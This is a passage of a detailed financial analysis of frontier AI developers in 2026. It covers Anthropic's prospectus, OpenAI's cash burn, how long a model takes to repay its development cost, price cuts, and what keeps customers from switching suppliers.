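Anthropic warned investors in its prospectus that costs would increase and "our losses will continue," according to *Anthropic's S-1 shows $16.3 billion in revenue* (Nolan, 2026).

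### Accounting that could flatter future results

Anthropic spent $482 million on equipment in the first half of 2026, which Tully found surprisingly low. Damodaran also found little sign of investment in compute in its capital spending or balance sheet. Anthropic had mostly bought computing as a service, so its suppliers paid for the chips and Anthropic recorded an expense as the capacity became available.

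It is now leasing more of the equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chipmaker Broadcom, or about $32 billion a year. Strauss and O'Reilly warned that this changes what its reported profit means, because companies account for such leases more like purchased equipment.

For example, suppose Larch pays $1.2 million a year for computing as a service, all of which is an operating cost. If Larch instead leases the same chips and accounts for them as a purchase on credit, it might record $1 million a year for wear on the chips and $200,000 of interest. Interest is not an operating cost, so Larch's operating profit rises by $200,000 without any improvement in the business.

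The effect on cash flow would be larger. Larch's repayments on the lease would count as financing rather than operations, so its cash from operations would rise by about $1 million a year. Investors who compare Anthropic's results before and after the change will need to add the lease payments back to its costs.

*Anthropic, First Read* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) emphasized that Anthropic books cloud sales gross, counting the full sale as revenue, including the cloud partner's share. This also makes its revenue-to-compute ratio look better. More than 40 percent of revenue comes through the marketplaces of Amazon, Google and Microsoft. If, for illustration, the partners kept 30 cents of each dollar of those sales, counting only Anthropic's share would lower its third-quarter ratio from 1.72 to about 1.5.

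### OpenAI's cash burn

OpenAI is losing far more than Anthropic. It expects to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026 and another $40 billion in 2027, according to The Information's *OpenAI Expects Cash Burn to Surge to $45 Billion This Year* (2026), which cited people familiar with OpenAI's finances. In February, OpenAI had planned to burn $25 billion in 2026.

OpenAI is expected to burn $45 billion in cash in 2026, most of it after the first quarter. *OpenAI 今年现金消耗预计达 450 亿美元* (杨, 2026), a Chinese summary of The Information's report, puts OpenAI's cash burn at $8 billion for all of 2025 and $3.7 billion for the first quarter of 2026. To reach $45 billion, OpenAI would have to burn an average of almost $14 billion in each of the other three quarters. The summary attributes the increase mainly to large compute contracts and to hardware projects, including OpenAI's own AI chip and a consumer device.

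In the third quarter, OpenAI had revenue of about $10 billion and an operating loss of $13.5 billion. *OpenAI expects $45bn cash burn, says ‘enterprise run rate doubled’* (Dina, 2026) credits the loss figure to the Financial Times. OpenAI therefore spent about $23.5 billion, $6 billion more than Anthropic, which had much higher revenue.

OpenAI and Anthropic book cloud sales differently, but this does not explain the gap in their losses, because the booking method changes revenue and not the size of the loss. Both OpenAI's loss and Anthropic's $567 million loss include pay in shares.

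Free users probably explain some of the difference. Most people who use ChatGPT pay nothing, while Anthropic earns most of its money from businesses. The reported figures do not separate OpenAI's spending on free users from its spending on training, so they are not enough to test Brockman's claim of a positive margin.

OpenAI had costs of $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.9 billion in 2025, according to Cape Fear Advisors' report on its leaked accounts, but it burned only $8 billion in cash. Some of the costs must have required no cash that year, either because OpenAI paid them in shares or because the bills were not yet due. About half of the costs went to Microsoft, its largest supplier of compute and a major shareholder.

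OpenAI had more than $100 billion in cash at the end of September, enough for about two years at its current rate of cash burn. It forecasts that revenue will triple from $35 billion in 2026 to about $105 billion in 2027. If revenue rises by $70 billion and cash burn falls by only $5 billion, spending must rise by roughly $65 billion. If revenue falls short of the forecast, OpenAI would burn more cash unless it cut spending. Its flat sales in October and November make a shortfall more likely.

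### SpaceX, Zhipu and MiniMax

SpaceX's AI segment, which includes xAI and is now called Super Intelligence, had revenue of $7.56 billion in the third quarter of 2026, more than nine times the $813 million of a year earlier. It also spent $16.4 billion on equipment and buildings, according to EconoTimes' *SpaceX AI Segment Posts $7.56 Billion in Revenue, $16.44 Billion in Capex* (2026).

SpaceX may earn little of its AI revenue from xAI's own models. *SpaceX posts first operating profit as public company* (Gerut, 2026) attributed the revenue to leasing out computing, the acquisition of the programming tool Cursor, xAI's chatbot Grok, and reported deals with Anthropic and Google. SpaceX did not identify its customers' industries. Anthropic buys some of its compute, its largest expense, from SpaceX, and that spending is probably part of SpaceX's AI revenue. Their contracts have 90-day notice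 terms, so this income may be less secure than it looks.

SpaceX's operating profit for the quarter includes its rocket and satellite businesses and does not yet reflect most of the spending on AI. If the equipment lasts five years, the $16.4 billion will add about $800 million to costs each quarter. SpaceX paid the cash up front, whereas Anthropic has mostly left its suppliers to do so.

The two Chinese developers lost far more relative to their size before they listed. Zhipu's net loss was 12 times its revenue in the first half of 2025, and MiniMax's was almost 10 times its revenue in the first nine months. These losses may include paper charges like Anthropic's, because Chinese startups often raise money through preferred shares that they must revalue as the company grows.

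Zhipu earned about 17 cents for each dollar it spent on computing services in the first half of 2025. Anthropic earned about 58 cents for each dollar it spent on computing in the first nine months of that year, and was still losing money on its operations. A developer with few customers spreads the cost of training over much smaller sales, so a small company's losses are weak evidence of whether it could serve customers at a profit.

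## Can a model repay its development cost before it is replaced?

A developer that earns a good margin on every sale can still lose money on a model, because the model costs a great deal to develop and customers may soon move to a better one. Whether it pays depends on its development cost, its monthly revenue, the margin on that revenue, and its commercial life, meaning how long customers go on buying it in quantity. The time it needs is:

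months to repay = development cost ÷ (monthly revenue × margin)

Suppose a developer spends $5 billion on a model that brings in $1.5 billion a month, and half of that revenue goes to inference. The remaining $750 million a month would repay the development cost in 6.7 months. If a better model takes its customers after five months, the first model will have repaid $3.75 billion, or 75 percent of its development cost.

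Repayment time depends as much on the margin as on sales. At a 70 percent margin, the same model would repay its development cost in 4.8 months, just before it is replaced. At 30 percent, it would need 11 months. Real sales rise after a release and fall as customers move to other models, so the monthly sales figure has to be an average over the model's whole life.

### Profitable models in a loss-making company

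Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued on the podcast Cheeky Pint in August 2025 that an AI company can lose money every year even if each of its models is profitable. In his example, quoted in *AI Models as Standalone P&Ls*, a company trains a model for $100 million in 2023, and the model brings in $200 million in 2024. But the company also spends $1 billion on the next model in 2024, so it loses $800 million that year and $8 billion the year after.

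Suppose a company spends 1 on its first model, 3 on its second and 9 on its third, then 9 a year after that. Each model earns twice its cost in the following year.

| Year | Earned by last year's model | Spent on the next model | Result for the year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |
| 2 | 2 | 3 | −1 |
| 3 | 6 | 9 | −3 |
| 4 | 18 | 9 | +9 |

In this example, the company loses money for three years even though every model is a good investment, and its profit in the fourth year more than covers the losses. It makes a profit in any year when the last model's return, as a multiple of its cost, is larger than the growth in spending. In years 2 and 3, spending triples but the previous model returns only twice its cost, so the company loses money. In year 4, spending stops growing and the company makes a profit.

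"Earned" has to mean revenue minus the cost of serving customers. If each model's revenue were double its development cost and the margin were 50 percent, each model would only recover its development cost, and the results would be −1, −2, −6 and 0.

The arithmetic is right, but we cannot confirm its assumptions from early losses. Suppose the second model earned only 1.5 times its cost, and the third earned only as much as it cost. The company's annual results would be −1, −1, −4.5 and 0, and it would never recover its losses. Its accounts for the first two years would still match those of the company in the table.

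### Whether returns can stay that high

The faster spending grows, the harder it is for each model to earn twice its development cost. Anthropic's compute spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold, according to *The finances of AI* by Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks the industry's growth. Anthropic spent $433 million on compute in 2023 and nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026 alone. If Anthropic's development spending grows as fast as its compute spending, each generation of its models has to earn four times as much as the last to keep the same return.

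Anthropic's models probably repaid their development cost before being replaced in early 2026. Garfinkle (2026), in *Anthropic’s S-1 embodies all the contradictions of the AI boom*, reported that the company spent about $9.7 billion on compute for model research in the first half of the year. Its entire compute bill for those months was about $8.9 billion, so the $9.7 billion is probably its whole research budget, including staff.

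If so, Anthropic earned about $9.0 billion before research costs in the half year, since its operating loss after those costs was $0.7 billion. The models that earned this money were developed mostly in 2025 and early 2026. Anthropic's compute bill for 2025, including the cost of serving customers, was about $7.4 billion. The models had therefore probably repaid most or all of their development cost within six months.

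Their successors cost more to develop. To double the money it spent on research in those six months, Anthropic would have to earn about $19 billion, after all its other costs, from the models that research produced. Its sales growth slowed sharply in the third quarter, as some of those models were going on sale.

### Whether spending can stop rising

The profit in year 4 of the table depends on the company holding its spending at 9 and still selling the third model for a full year. That could happen if larger models stopped being much better than smaller ones, which Amodei has described as one way the losses could end. No developer would then gain much by spending more. But competitors would also have time to match the third model's quality, and might force prices down.

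It is riskier for one company to stop spending while its competitors continue. If a competitor took the company's customers halfway through year 4, the third model would earn 9 instead of 18, and the company would only break even.

Anthropic's spending is set to rise substantially. It has about $69.8 billion of compute and infrastructure commitments due in the year to September 2027, according to Yicai, compared with a current rate of about $40 billion a year. Some of the increase will serve customers and should bring in revenue immediately, but contracts of this size make a pause in spending unlikely over the next year.

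### Whether the failures count

The claim that every model is profitable is much easier to make if a model's cost includes only its final training run, and not failed experiments or models that never go on sale. Suppose the company in the table spent another 50 cents on failed research for every dollar it spent on a model it sold. Its return would fall from 2 to 1.33. If it spent another dollar instead of 50 cents, it would only break even.

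Customers pay for the models that work, so revenue from those models also has to cover the cost of failed research. Company-wide accounts include that cost, but they also include research on models not yet on sale, which makes a growing company look worse than it is.

### What GPT-5 earned

The most detailed public attempt to test Amodei's claim looks at a competitor's model, OpenAI's GPT-5. In *Can AI companies become profitable?*, written for Epoch AI, Sevilla, Petrovic and Ho (2026) estimated whether GPT-5 repaid its cost while it was OpenAI's main model, from August 7 to December 11, 2025. They had no revenue figures for individual models, so they counted all of OpenAI's sales in those four months.

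OpenAI's revenue passed $1 billion a month in July 2025 and reached about $1.7 billion a month by the end of the year. The study assumed an average of about $1.5 billion a month over about four months, for total revenue of $6 billion. It estimated inference spending for those months at about $4 billion by allocating OpenAI's reported 2025 total in proportion to revenue. That left a gross profit of about $2 billion, or a margin of about 30 percent.

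Non-research staff cost about another $1 billion, mostly in shares. Sales and marketing cost $0.5 billion, and legal and office expenses were $0.2 billion. These costs used up almost all the gross profit, so OpenAI roughly broke even before research costs. It also owed Microsoft about 20 percent of its revenue under their partnership, which probably left it with a loss even before research.

Sevilla and his co-authors found no clear way to decide how much of OpenAI's research and development spending, about $15 billion in 2025, belonged to GPT-5. They counted only the roughly $5 billion spent in the four months between the release of its earlier o3 model in April and the release of GPT-5 in August. By that count, GPT-5 earned back about 40 percent of its development cost, before subtracting staff and marketing costs.

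With $1.5 billion of monthly revenue and a 30 percent margin, GPT-5 would have needed about 11 months to repay its $5 billion development cost, but it was replaced after about four. Even at a 45 percent margin, the top of the study's range, it would have needed more than seven months. Repaying the cost in four months would have required an 83 percent margin.

Serving free users accounts for much of the shortfall. The study's notes cite a report that OpenAI spent $8 billion or more on inference in 2025, about $4.5 billion of it on paying customers. Applying that share to the GPT-5 months gives a margin of about 63 percent on paying customers alone, at which GPT-5 would have earned back roughly three-quarters of its development cost. This estimate leaves out the cost of serving free users, whom OpenAI relies on for future subscribers.

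These estimates could be wrong by a wide margin. The split of staff between research and other work was a guess, and the $5 billion includes research for other products and later models but leaves out work on GPT-5 before April. In March, Epoch raised its estimate of the inference cost and lowered its estimate of the marketing cost after prompting from people familiar with the matter. Epoch has commercial relationships with OpenAI and Anthropic, though neither company reviewed the study.

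Later evidence suggests that the study, if anything, underestimated OpenAI's costs. Scaling its estimate of running costs up to the full year and adding research and Microsoft's share gives a total of about $30 billion for 2025, compared with $34 billion in OpenAI's leaked accounts.

The result also looks unfavorable if OpenAI has longer to recover its research spending. To recover the $15 billion it spent on research in 2025 from its expected 2026 revenue of $35 billion, OpenAI would have to keep 43 cents of each dollar after inference costs. The study's estimate for late 2025 was about 30 cents, which would recover about 70 percent of the spending.

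### How long models keep selling

GPT-5 was OpenAI's flagship model for only four months, partly because of competition. Google released Gemini 3 Pro, which was arguably better, within about three months of GPT-5's launch. Sevilla and his co-authors compared frontier models to infrastructure that loses its value quickly, because a developer has to make money from a model before a competitor or a successor makes it obsolete.

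There is little data on how quickly sales of a model fade. The best is still Anthropic's third-quarter figure, which shows that more than 80 percent of revenue came from models at most six months old. That share makes the decline in older models' sales look steeper than it was, because Anthropic's total sales had also grown very fast. Models released before April brought in all of the first quarter's $4.7 billion of revenue and still brought in up to $3.4 billion in the third quarter.

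A developer often replaces its own model. Anthropic's Opus 5.5 cut customers' cost per task by 40 percent compared with Opus 5 (Rijo, 2026, *Claude Opus 5.5 cuts cost per task 40%, Anthropic IPO filing says*). A customer who switches pays Anthropic 40 percent less for the same work, so Anthropic keeps the same revenue only if that customer does 67 percent more tasks. Losing some revenue this way is still far better for Anthropic than losing the customer to OpenAI.

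Some of Opus 5.5's customers came to it from earlier models, and some will move on to its successor, so the split of earnings between the models is partly arbitrary. This is a problem for the idea that each model is a separate company. Customers who stay are also the best argument against Epoch's pessimistic result, because most of GPT-5's buyers moved to GPT-5.2 in December 2025 rather than leaving OpenAI.

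For a company that must always be developing its next model, a better test is whether its current sales cover its current research. Anthropic's earnings before research covered about 93 percent of its research spending in the first half of 2026, if the $9.7 billion is its full research budget. By the study's figures, OpenAI had about $4.3 billion left after paying for inference in 2025. That was 29 percent of its research spending, even before subtracting sales costs and most staff costs. Early 2026 was an exceptionally good time for Anthropic, but the gap is too wide for timing alone to explain.

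### Using AI to develop AI

Anthropic hopes to change these sums by having its models do much of the research. Mowshowitz reads this as the core business plan in its prospectus, and wrote that Anthropic expects to lose to its rivals if the plan fails. The company calls the goal "closing the loop", meaning that AI agents would become capable enough to build and train new models themselves. Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that this had not happened yet and was not inevitable. It also reported that its engineers were shipping eight times as much code per quarter as they had on average from 2021 to 2025.

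In its amended prospectus of November 2, Anthropic told investors that future models might soon cross a threshold in its Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing the risks of more capable models. *Anthropic Flags RSI Threshold Nearing in S-1A* (Hunt, 2026) quotes the threshold as "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI." Yicai reports that the test is whether one year of progress equals two years at the pace of 2018 to 2024. Anthropic has not found that any current model meets it.

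Faster research could lower the cost of each model. AI agents could catch failing experiments early, write the code for training runs, and find ways to get the same quality from fewer chips. Lower inference costs would also raise the margin. If the $5 billion model cost half as much to develop, it would repay that cost in 3.3 months instead of 6.7, and over a five-month life it would earn 150 percent of its cost instead of 75 percent.

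But faster research could also shorten the life of each model. If every leading developer made progress twice as fast, a model that would have lasted five months might last two and a half. If it also cost half as much, it would still earn back 75 percent of its cost. Automation improves the return only if it reduces a model's cost by a larger proportion than its commercial life.

So far, development costs have not fallen. Anthropic's research spending in the first half of 2026 was larger than its whole compute bill for 2025, although its engineers were producing far more code. This is what one would expect if chips limit research more than programmers do, since agents that can propose and run ten times as many experiments need more computing power. The extra spending may have bought better models, and the growth in Anthropic's sales suggests that much of it did. But writing more code is weak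 evidence that a given model has become cheaper to develop.

Automating research would be worth far more to a developer if no competitor could do it. That company could replace its models every few months and keep its customers, while its competitors fell further behind. If several companies automate their research around the same time, most of the benefit probably goes to customers, who get better models sooner. By Mowshowitz's account, Anthropic needs the plan partly to avoid falling behind. That is a reason to spend the money, but it doesn't show that the return will be high.

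Investors may find it hard to tell which of these is happening. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic警示：AI递归自我改进近在眼前* (2026), a Chinese report on the amended filing, Anthropic admitted that it had missed large increases in the speed of its own research and might miss them again. The report added that skeptics could see the warning as promotion. That is possible, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits, so the warning is weak evidence either way.

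Anthropic also does not intend to let Claude design successive models without meaningful human supervision, even if that becomes possible. This limits the labor it can save, and a less careful competitor could move faster. Anthropic also warned in its filing that capabilities could improve faster than it can develop and test its safety measures. If it then held back a finished model, it would earn nothing from a model it had already paid to develop. For the $5 billion model with a five-month life, a one-month delay would cost $750 million, a fifth of its earnings, unless competitors were delayed too.

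## How long does a technical lead last, and what keeps customers from leaving?

Competitors can force down a model's price, making it harder for the model to repay its development cost. Companies with high fixed costs and nearly identical products are most at risk. Suppose Larch and its competitor Alder now have the same costs. Each spent $7 million on research and sells a million patent translations a year at $10. A translation costs $4 to deliver, so each company has $6 million a year left to put toward its research cost.

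If customers cannot tell the two services apart, Alder can cut its price to $9 and take all of Larch's customers. It would then keep $5 on each of two million translations, or $10 million. Larch would do better to charge $8 than to sell nothing, because it has already spent its research money. The price cuts stop at around $4, where both companies cover the cost of delivery but neither recovers any of its $7 million.

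The price cuts stop earlier if Alder has no spare chips to serve Larch's customers. A similar shortage protected prices in the spring of 2026, when demand for Anthropic's programming tool, Claude Code, was so strong that the service often failed, according to 凤凰网's *AI价格战升温* (2026), which relays a Wall Street Journal report. Investors use the word "moat" for anything that stops rivals from taking a company's customers or forcing down its prices.

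### The price war of 2026

In July, OpenAI and Anthropic both charged $5 per million input tokens for their main models. By the end of September, OpenAI charged $2. The table uses list prices collected in *OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026), except for the last row, which is from *Anthropic交表同日，OpenAI新模型价格砍半* (吕, 2026).

| Date in 2026 | Model | Reading a million tokens | Writing a million tokens | A task that reads 500,000 and writes 50,000 |
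|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | GPT-5.6 Sol | $5 | $30 | $4.00 |
| July 24 | Claude Opus 5 | $5 | $25 | $3.75 |
| August 21 | GPT-5.6 Sol, new price | $4 | $20 | $3.00 |
| September 22 | Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $20 | $3.00 |
| September 29 | GPT-6.1 Sol | $2 | $10 | $1.50 |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra (mid-range) | $1 | $5 | $0.75 |

The actual savings on long tasks were probably larger. An agent rereads the whole earlier conversation at each step, and developers charge a much lower rate for text the model has already read. OpenAI cut that rate by 80 percent between GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-6.1 Sol, and Anthropic cut it by 60 percent between Opus 5 and Opus 5.5.

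The price of a given level of quality can fall even faster. On September 3 OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, its strongest model at the time, at $10 for reading and $50 for writing. GPT-6.1 Sol followed 26 days later at a fifth of those prices. Woolf found the two comparable. That is one programmer's judgment of one pair of models, but when OpenAI released Terra, it also recommended either model for the hardest programming work.

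OpenAI released a new version of Terra on the day Anthropic published its prospectus. It cost half as much as the previous version and a tenth as much as Astra, and OpenAI said it came close to the company's flagship on some tests.

In July, OpenAI cut the price of its smallest model, Luna, by 80 percent, three weeks after launch by Axios' count. It said in *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) that the model had helped make itself cheaper to run and that customers would get the savings. Woolf saw another motive in OpenAI's own chart of quality against cost. At the old price, Luna would have lost to DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese open-weight model, which anyone can download and run. Both explanations are probably right. Efficiency made the cut affordable, but a company without competitors would have kept more of the savings.

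Some analysts had expected the price cuts to be limited to cheaper models. In July, *Anthropic Is Winning on Value, Not Price* (Rolfes, PitchBook, 2026) argued that OpenAI and Anthropic were defending high prices on their best models. Rolfes wrote that he would be wrong if either company cut its flagship price by 15 percent or more before August 31. On August 21, OpenAI cut the price of GPT-5.6 Sol by 20 percent for reading and 33 percent for writing (AWS, *Amazon Bedrock announces reduced pricing for OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol*, 2026). Anthropic held its Opus price for another month, then cut it by 20 percent within hours of an OpenAI release (Nolan, *What AI slowdown?*, 2026).

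Anthropic estimates that it lost $600 million to price cuts and discounts between the second and third quarters, or 3.4 percent of what it would otherwise have earned. But Opus 5.5 went on sale on September 22, so its lower price affected just nine days of the quarter. The estimate also leaves out customers who moved work to a cheaper competitor, because that reduces usage rather than price. The effect on the fourth quarter will almost certainly be larger.

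So far, usage has grown faster than prices have fallen. Customers of Vercel, a web hosting company that also passes developers' requests on to many models, used 59 percent more tokens in July, according to Morningstar. The average price per token fell 13.6 percent, so their spending rose 37 percent. By October the average price was 43 percent of April's and total spending was still rising, so customers must have been using more than 2.3 times as many tokens as in April. Part of the fall in price came from customers choosing cheaper models, not from AI companies cutting prices.

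AI spending across a wider group of companies has slowed. Kharazian (2026) reported in *New Fronts in the AI Trade Part 1* that AI spending by customers of the card company Ramp rose only 1.65 percent from September to October, or about 22 percent a year if that pace continued.

Growing usage does not solve Larch's problem either. If the price has fallen to the $4 cost of delivery, selling four times as many translations still leaves no money for research.

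### A better model

A developer with a clearly better model can charge several times more than its competitors, because failures cost customers more than tokens do. Rolfes worked this out for an agent's task that reads 60,000 tokens and writes 12,000. He assumed that each failed attempt wastes $17 of staff time. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 cost $0.60 per attempt, and he supposed that it succeeded nine times in ten. Meta's Muse Spark cost about $0.13, and he supposed that it succeeded three times in four. The cost of a finished task is the price of an attempt plus the average cost of failure, divided by the success rate:

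- Opus 4.8: ($0.60 + 0.10 × $17) ÷ 0.90 = $2.56
- Muse Spark: ($0.126 + 0.25 × $17) ÷ 0.75 = $5.83

The cheaper model costs more than twice as much per finished task. But Rolfes assumed the success rates rather than measuring them, and the result depends on them. Muse Spark would cost the same as Opus per finished task if it succeeded 87.6 percent of the time. Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro would cost $2.62 per finished task at a success rate of 88 percent. At 90 percent, the rate he assumed for Opus, it would cost $2.18, about 15 percent less than Opus. So a large lead in reliability is worth a high price, but among the strongest models a difference of two percentage points can decide which costs least per finished task.

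Some customers pay more for a stronger model. Michael Szklarski, co-founder of the video game startup ReadyM, told the Journal that his company often needs the strongest models and prefers Anthropic's Fable 5.1, whose list price is five times that of GPT-6.1 Sol. He had come to an Anthropic event partly to ask its engineers how to reduce the cost.

A better model protects a company from competitors only if the lead lasts. Astra, which Woolf judged comparable to Fable 5.1, came out two days after Fable 5.1 and about three months after the original Fable 5. Open-weight models take somewhat longer to catch up. Epoch AI found in May 2026 that they had trailed the best closed models by an average of four months since January, on an index that combines many tests. Epoch had earlier estimated the gap at three months.

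The gap is wider on some skills. In September and October, Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* estimated it at about seven months on a test of furniture assembly and six to seven months on cybersecurity. The UK government's AI testing institute found a gap of four to seven months on cybersecurity in August, according to Semafor's *Open-weight AI models are catching up to the frontier, analysis finds* (2026).

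Public tests may understate how far behind open models are. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, found that they trailed by four to six months where the questions were public and eight to ten months where they were private. One likely reason is that developers can train on public questions, on purpose or by accident. Customers' own work is more like a private test, so the longer gap is probably closer to what they experience.

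All these figures measure how long ago a closed model reached the same level, not how much better the newest closed model is. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), Zhipu's GLM-5.2 scored 51 in June on an index by the testing firm Artificial Analysis, matching an OpenAI model released 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 scored 60.

A technical lead matters less to customers who don't need the strongest model. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues (2026) judge in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* that by August, Zhipu's GLM 5.3 and Moonshot's Kimi K3 could do many of the programming and agent tasks behind Anthropic's growth. By October, American companies were sending more of their simpler work to cheap Chinese open-weight models, the Journal reported. Many suppliers can therefore do by the fall what only the best model could do in the spring, so a developer needs a new model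 about twice a year to stay ahead.

### Integration into customers' work

A company can keep customers without a better model if switching to a competitor is difficult. PitchBook made this argument for Anthropic before its IPO. It estimated that a lead on benchmarks loses half its value in 6 to 12 months, but that switching costs do not decline over time. In its view, customers have built Claude Code so deeply into how they test and release software that they would not leave for a better model.

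If that were right, customers would mostly stay when a competitor became cheaper or better. The market gave them that choice in the summer of 2026, and many technology companies moved. Parekh (2026), in *AI: Anthropic's Margin, OpenAI's Opportunity*, relayed several cases from The Information:

- At Rippling, a maker of HR software, Anthropic's models did 57 percent of engineers' AI coding work in May and OpenAI's did 16 percent. By October OpenAI had 52 percent and Anthropic 18 percent.
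- Replit, which sells a programming app, moved most of its AI spending to OpenAI for a discount of more than 30 percent on a contract worth over $100 million a year. Changing the code took hours, and moving its products took a few days.
- Atomicwork, which automates IT support, began training new engineers on OpenAI's Codex after receiving free credits. It still expected to spend about $2 million on Claude Code this year, against almost $300,000 on Codex.

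Replit had planned to stay with Anthropic but left when Anthropic refused to renew an earlier discount unless Replit committed to spend more. Companies like Replit have the strongest reason to switch because they resell models inside their own products, so every dollar they save on tokens is profit.

Spending data show the same shift among technology companies. OpenRouter, a service that lets developers use many models through one connection, looked at about 120,000 businesses that use Anthropic or OpenAI. Anthropic's share of their spending on the two companies fell from three-quarters at the start of 2026 to about half in September.

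Anthropic and OpenAI have traded the lead among Ramp's customers. In May, 41 percent of these customers paid Anthropic and 39 percent paid OpenAI, and by July the shares were almost 44 and almost 40 percent, according to *OpenAI випереджає Anthropic серед бізнес-користувачів* (Сизов, 2026). In mid-September OpenAI overtook Anthropic in spending for the first time since December, but Anthropic was narrowly ahead again by the end of that week.

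New models explain much of this movement. Several startup founders and analysts told the Journal that the release of GPT-5.6 in June was the turning point. David Hsu, chief executive of the software company Retool, said it was a major reason his company now mainly uses OpenAI, which costs about 20 percent less than Anthropic would. David Zhu of the sales startup Reevo moved work to OpenAI to save money and avoid depending on one developer, but said his preference could change again.

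These companies are probably not typical of Anthropic's customers. OpenRouter's data come mostly from AI startups, and Ramp's lean toward fast-growing technology firms. Menlo Ventures, an investor in Anthropic, surveyed 495 US businesses in November 2025 and estimated that Anthropic received 40 percent of all business spending on models, up from 12 percent in 2023, according to AllMind's *Anthropic IPO Preview*.

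Anthropic's accounts suggest that its large customers have been steadier than the startups. If the large customers supplied their usual 74 percent of revenue in the third quarter, they spent about $12.5 billion. That is probably around twice OpenAI's business sales, which made up more than half of its $10 billion of revenue, according to Rike and Buchanan (2026) in *AI to ROI News & Analysis*. Some of that gap exists because the two companies book cloud sales differently.

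Anthropic's total sales also held up through a quarter in which OpenAI was cheaper and, by Mowshowitz's account, customers disliked several of Anthropic's models. So integration probably slows departures, at least among large companies, though these companies may simply take longer to decide to leave. Rolfes himself told Lauricella in *Anthropic's IPO will be huge—and risky* that Anthropic still had to achieve deep integration.

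Agents may make it harder for customers to leave. An assistant that reads a company's email, edits its documents and acts in its other software needs permissions, records of what it did, and staff who know how to supervise it. Rolfes expects the assistant's supplier to control which model does each task, and so to earn money on both difficult and routine work. OpenAI and Anthropic both sell such products, but neither has done so for long enough to show whether customers stay.

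### Trust and security approval

Many businesses cannot send their data to a supplier until their security and legal staff have approved the supplier. This requirement would protect approved suppliers from competitors if regulated customers, such as banks and hospitals, stayed with them after technology companies had left. Regulated customers might also pay more than others for the same model.

The evidence from 2026 mostly shows that an AI company can lose customers' trust faster than it can profit from it. Anthropic required Fable 5 customers to let it keep their data for 30 days, which it said was for safety. Retool promises in almost all its contracts to delete customer data, so Hsu decided not to use Fable at all. Anthropic later gave some customers control of the stored data.

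Approval also gives less protection when customers approve several suppliers. Businesses can now buy OpenAI's models through Amazon's cloud, which was already one of the main channels for Claude, so a company that trusts Amazon's service has less to check before it tries OpenAI. The two companies have competed on price even in banking, a regulated industry. After one US bank that used ChatGPT began moving some work to Claude, OpenAI doubled the bank's ChatGPT accounts to 500 and kept the price at about $40,000 a year, or less than $7 a month per account.

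Open-weight models avoid part of the problem, because a company can run them on its own computers and send its data to nobody.

### Distribution, and Google's three roles

A company with good distribution can put its model in front of people who already use its other products. Growing sales of a model that is no better or cheaper than its competitors would be a sign of a distribution moat. Google has the strongest position because it can offer Gemini through Search, its office software, Android phones and its cloud. OpenAI has ChatGPT's huge audience. For many of its sales, Anthropic depends on cloud companies that also sell competing models.

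Google is also Anthropic's supplier and shareholder. Rijo reported that Anthropic has committed to spend about $121.3 billion on Google's cloud, almost $7 billion more than a week earlier. Google has agreed to invest up to $40 billion in Anthropic, most of it only if Anthropic meets milestones.

A supplier can set prices that let it undercut a customer it competes with. Suppose Google spends $1 to answer a request on its own chips and charges Anthropic $1.50 for the same capacity. Google could sell Gemini's answer for $1.40 at a profit, while Anthropic would lose money at that price. These numbers are invented, but Rolfes thinks Google has the lowest costs in the industry because it designs its own chips and pays no outside chipmaker's margin. He also thinks competitors should fear Google most, since its advertising profits can fund low prices for a model that is close to the best.

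Google has good reasons not to push Anthropic too hard. If Anthropic failed, Google would lose one of its largest cloud customers and much of the value of its investment. Google probably does best if Anthropic keeps growing but pays much of its revenue to suppliers, including Google. Google is unlikely to control Anthropic through votes. Anthropic's strategic business partners hold mostly Class N shares, which normally carry no votes, according to Anthropic's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026).

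Other suppliers have similar conflicts. Microsoft, a major shareholder in OpenAI, is building its own alternatives to the Claude models it resells. SpaceX, which supplies Anthropic with compute, bought Cursor in June for more than $60 billion. Cursor had relied heavily on Claude and has since moved business to OpenAI and SpaceX's Grok.

### Scale in compute and the cost of entry

Scale would help the biggest developers keep their lead if they could serve each customer more cheaply than smaller ones. Anthropic's size has not yet given it that advantage, because it has had to pay extra for short-term compute. Its long-term contracts may lower its costs, but Google and OpenAI are also building at enormous scale.

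Outsiders cannot easily tell who has the lowest costs. Rolfes estimated in July that a leading model cost about $7 per million output tokens to serve, which left a margin of 72 percent at Opus's price of $25. At OpenAI's current price of $10 for GPT-6.1 Sol, the same cost would leave 30 percent. If a new generation of models had halved the cost, the margin would be 65 percent. According to Parekh, Anthropic has told partners that its existing models earn a gross margin of about 75 percent. If so, a competitor with the same costs could charge up to three-quarters less without losing money on each sale.

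OpenAI is offering discounts to win business while making very large losses. Rolfes expects such pricing to last only as long as lenders and investors fund it. A fall in funding could therefore raise prices, though Google and Meta could keep theirs low.

High costs keep most companies from matching the leading developers, but getting within several months of them takes far less money. Anthropic spent about $9.7 billion on research in the first half of 2026, which few companies can afford. Zhipu raised about $640 million when it listed in January, and in October Epoch ranked its GLM-5.3 first among open-weight models for cybersecurity.

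Thinking Machines, Moonshot and Alibaba all released or previewed very large open-weight models within five days in July. This suggests that the number of developers near the frontier is not shrinking, as it would be if entry were getting harder. Tunguz (2026), an investor, noted that the median leading open-weight model was only about 15 percent cheaper than OpenAI's GPT-5.2, while the cheapest, DeepSeek V4 Flash, was about 90 percent cheaper.

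Some large companies want more entrants. In August Nvidia agreed to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.9 billion. According to The Information, the purchase supports open models as a counterweight to Anthropic. Nvidia sells chips to nearly everyone who runs a model, so it benefits when no single developer has much power over it.

### Cloud computing, airlines or memory chips

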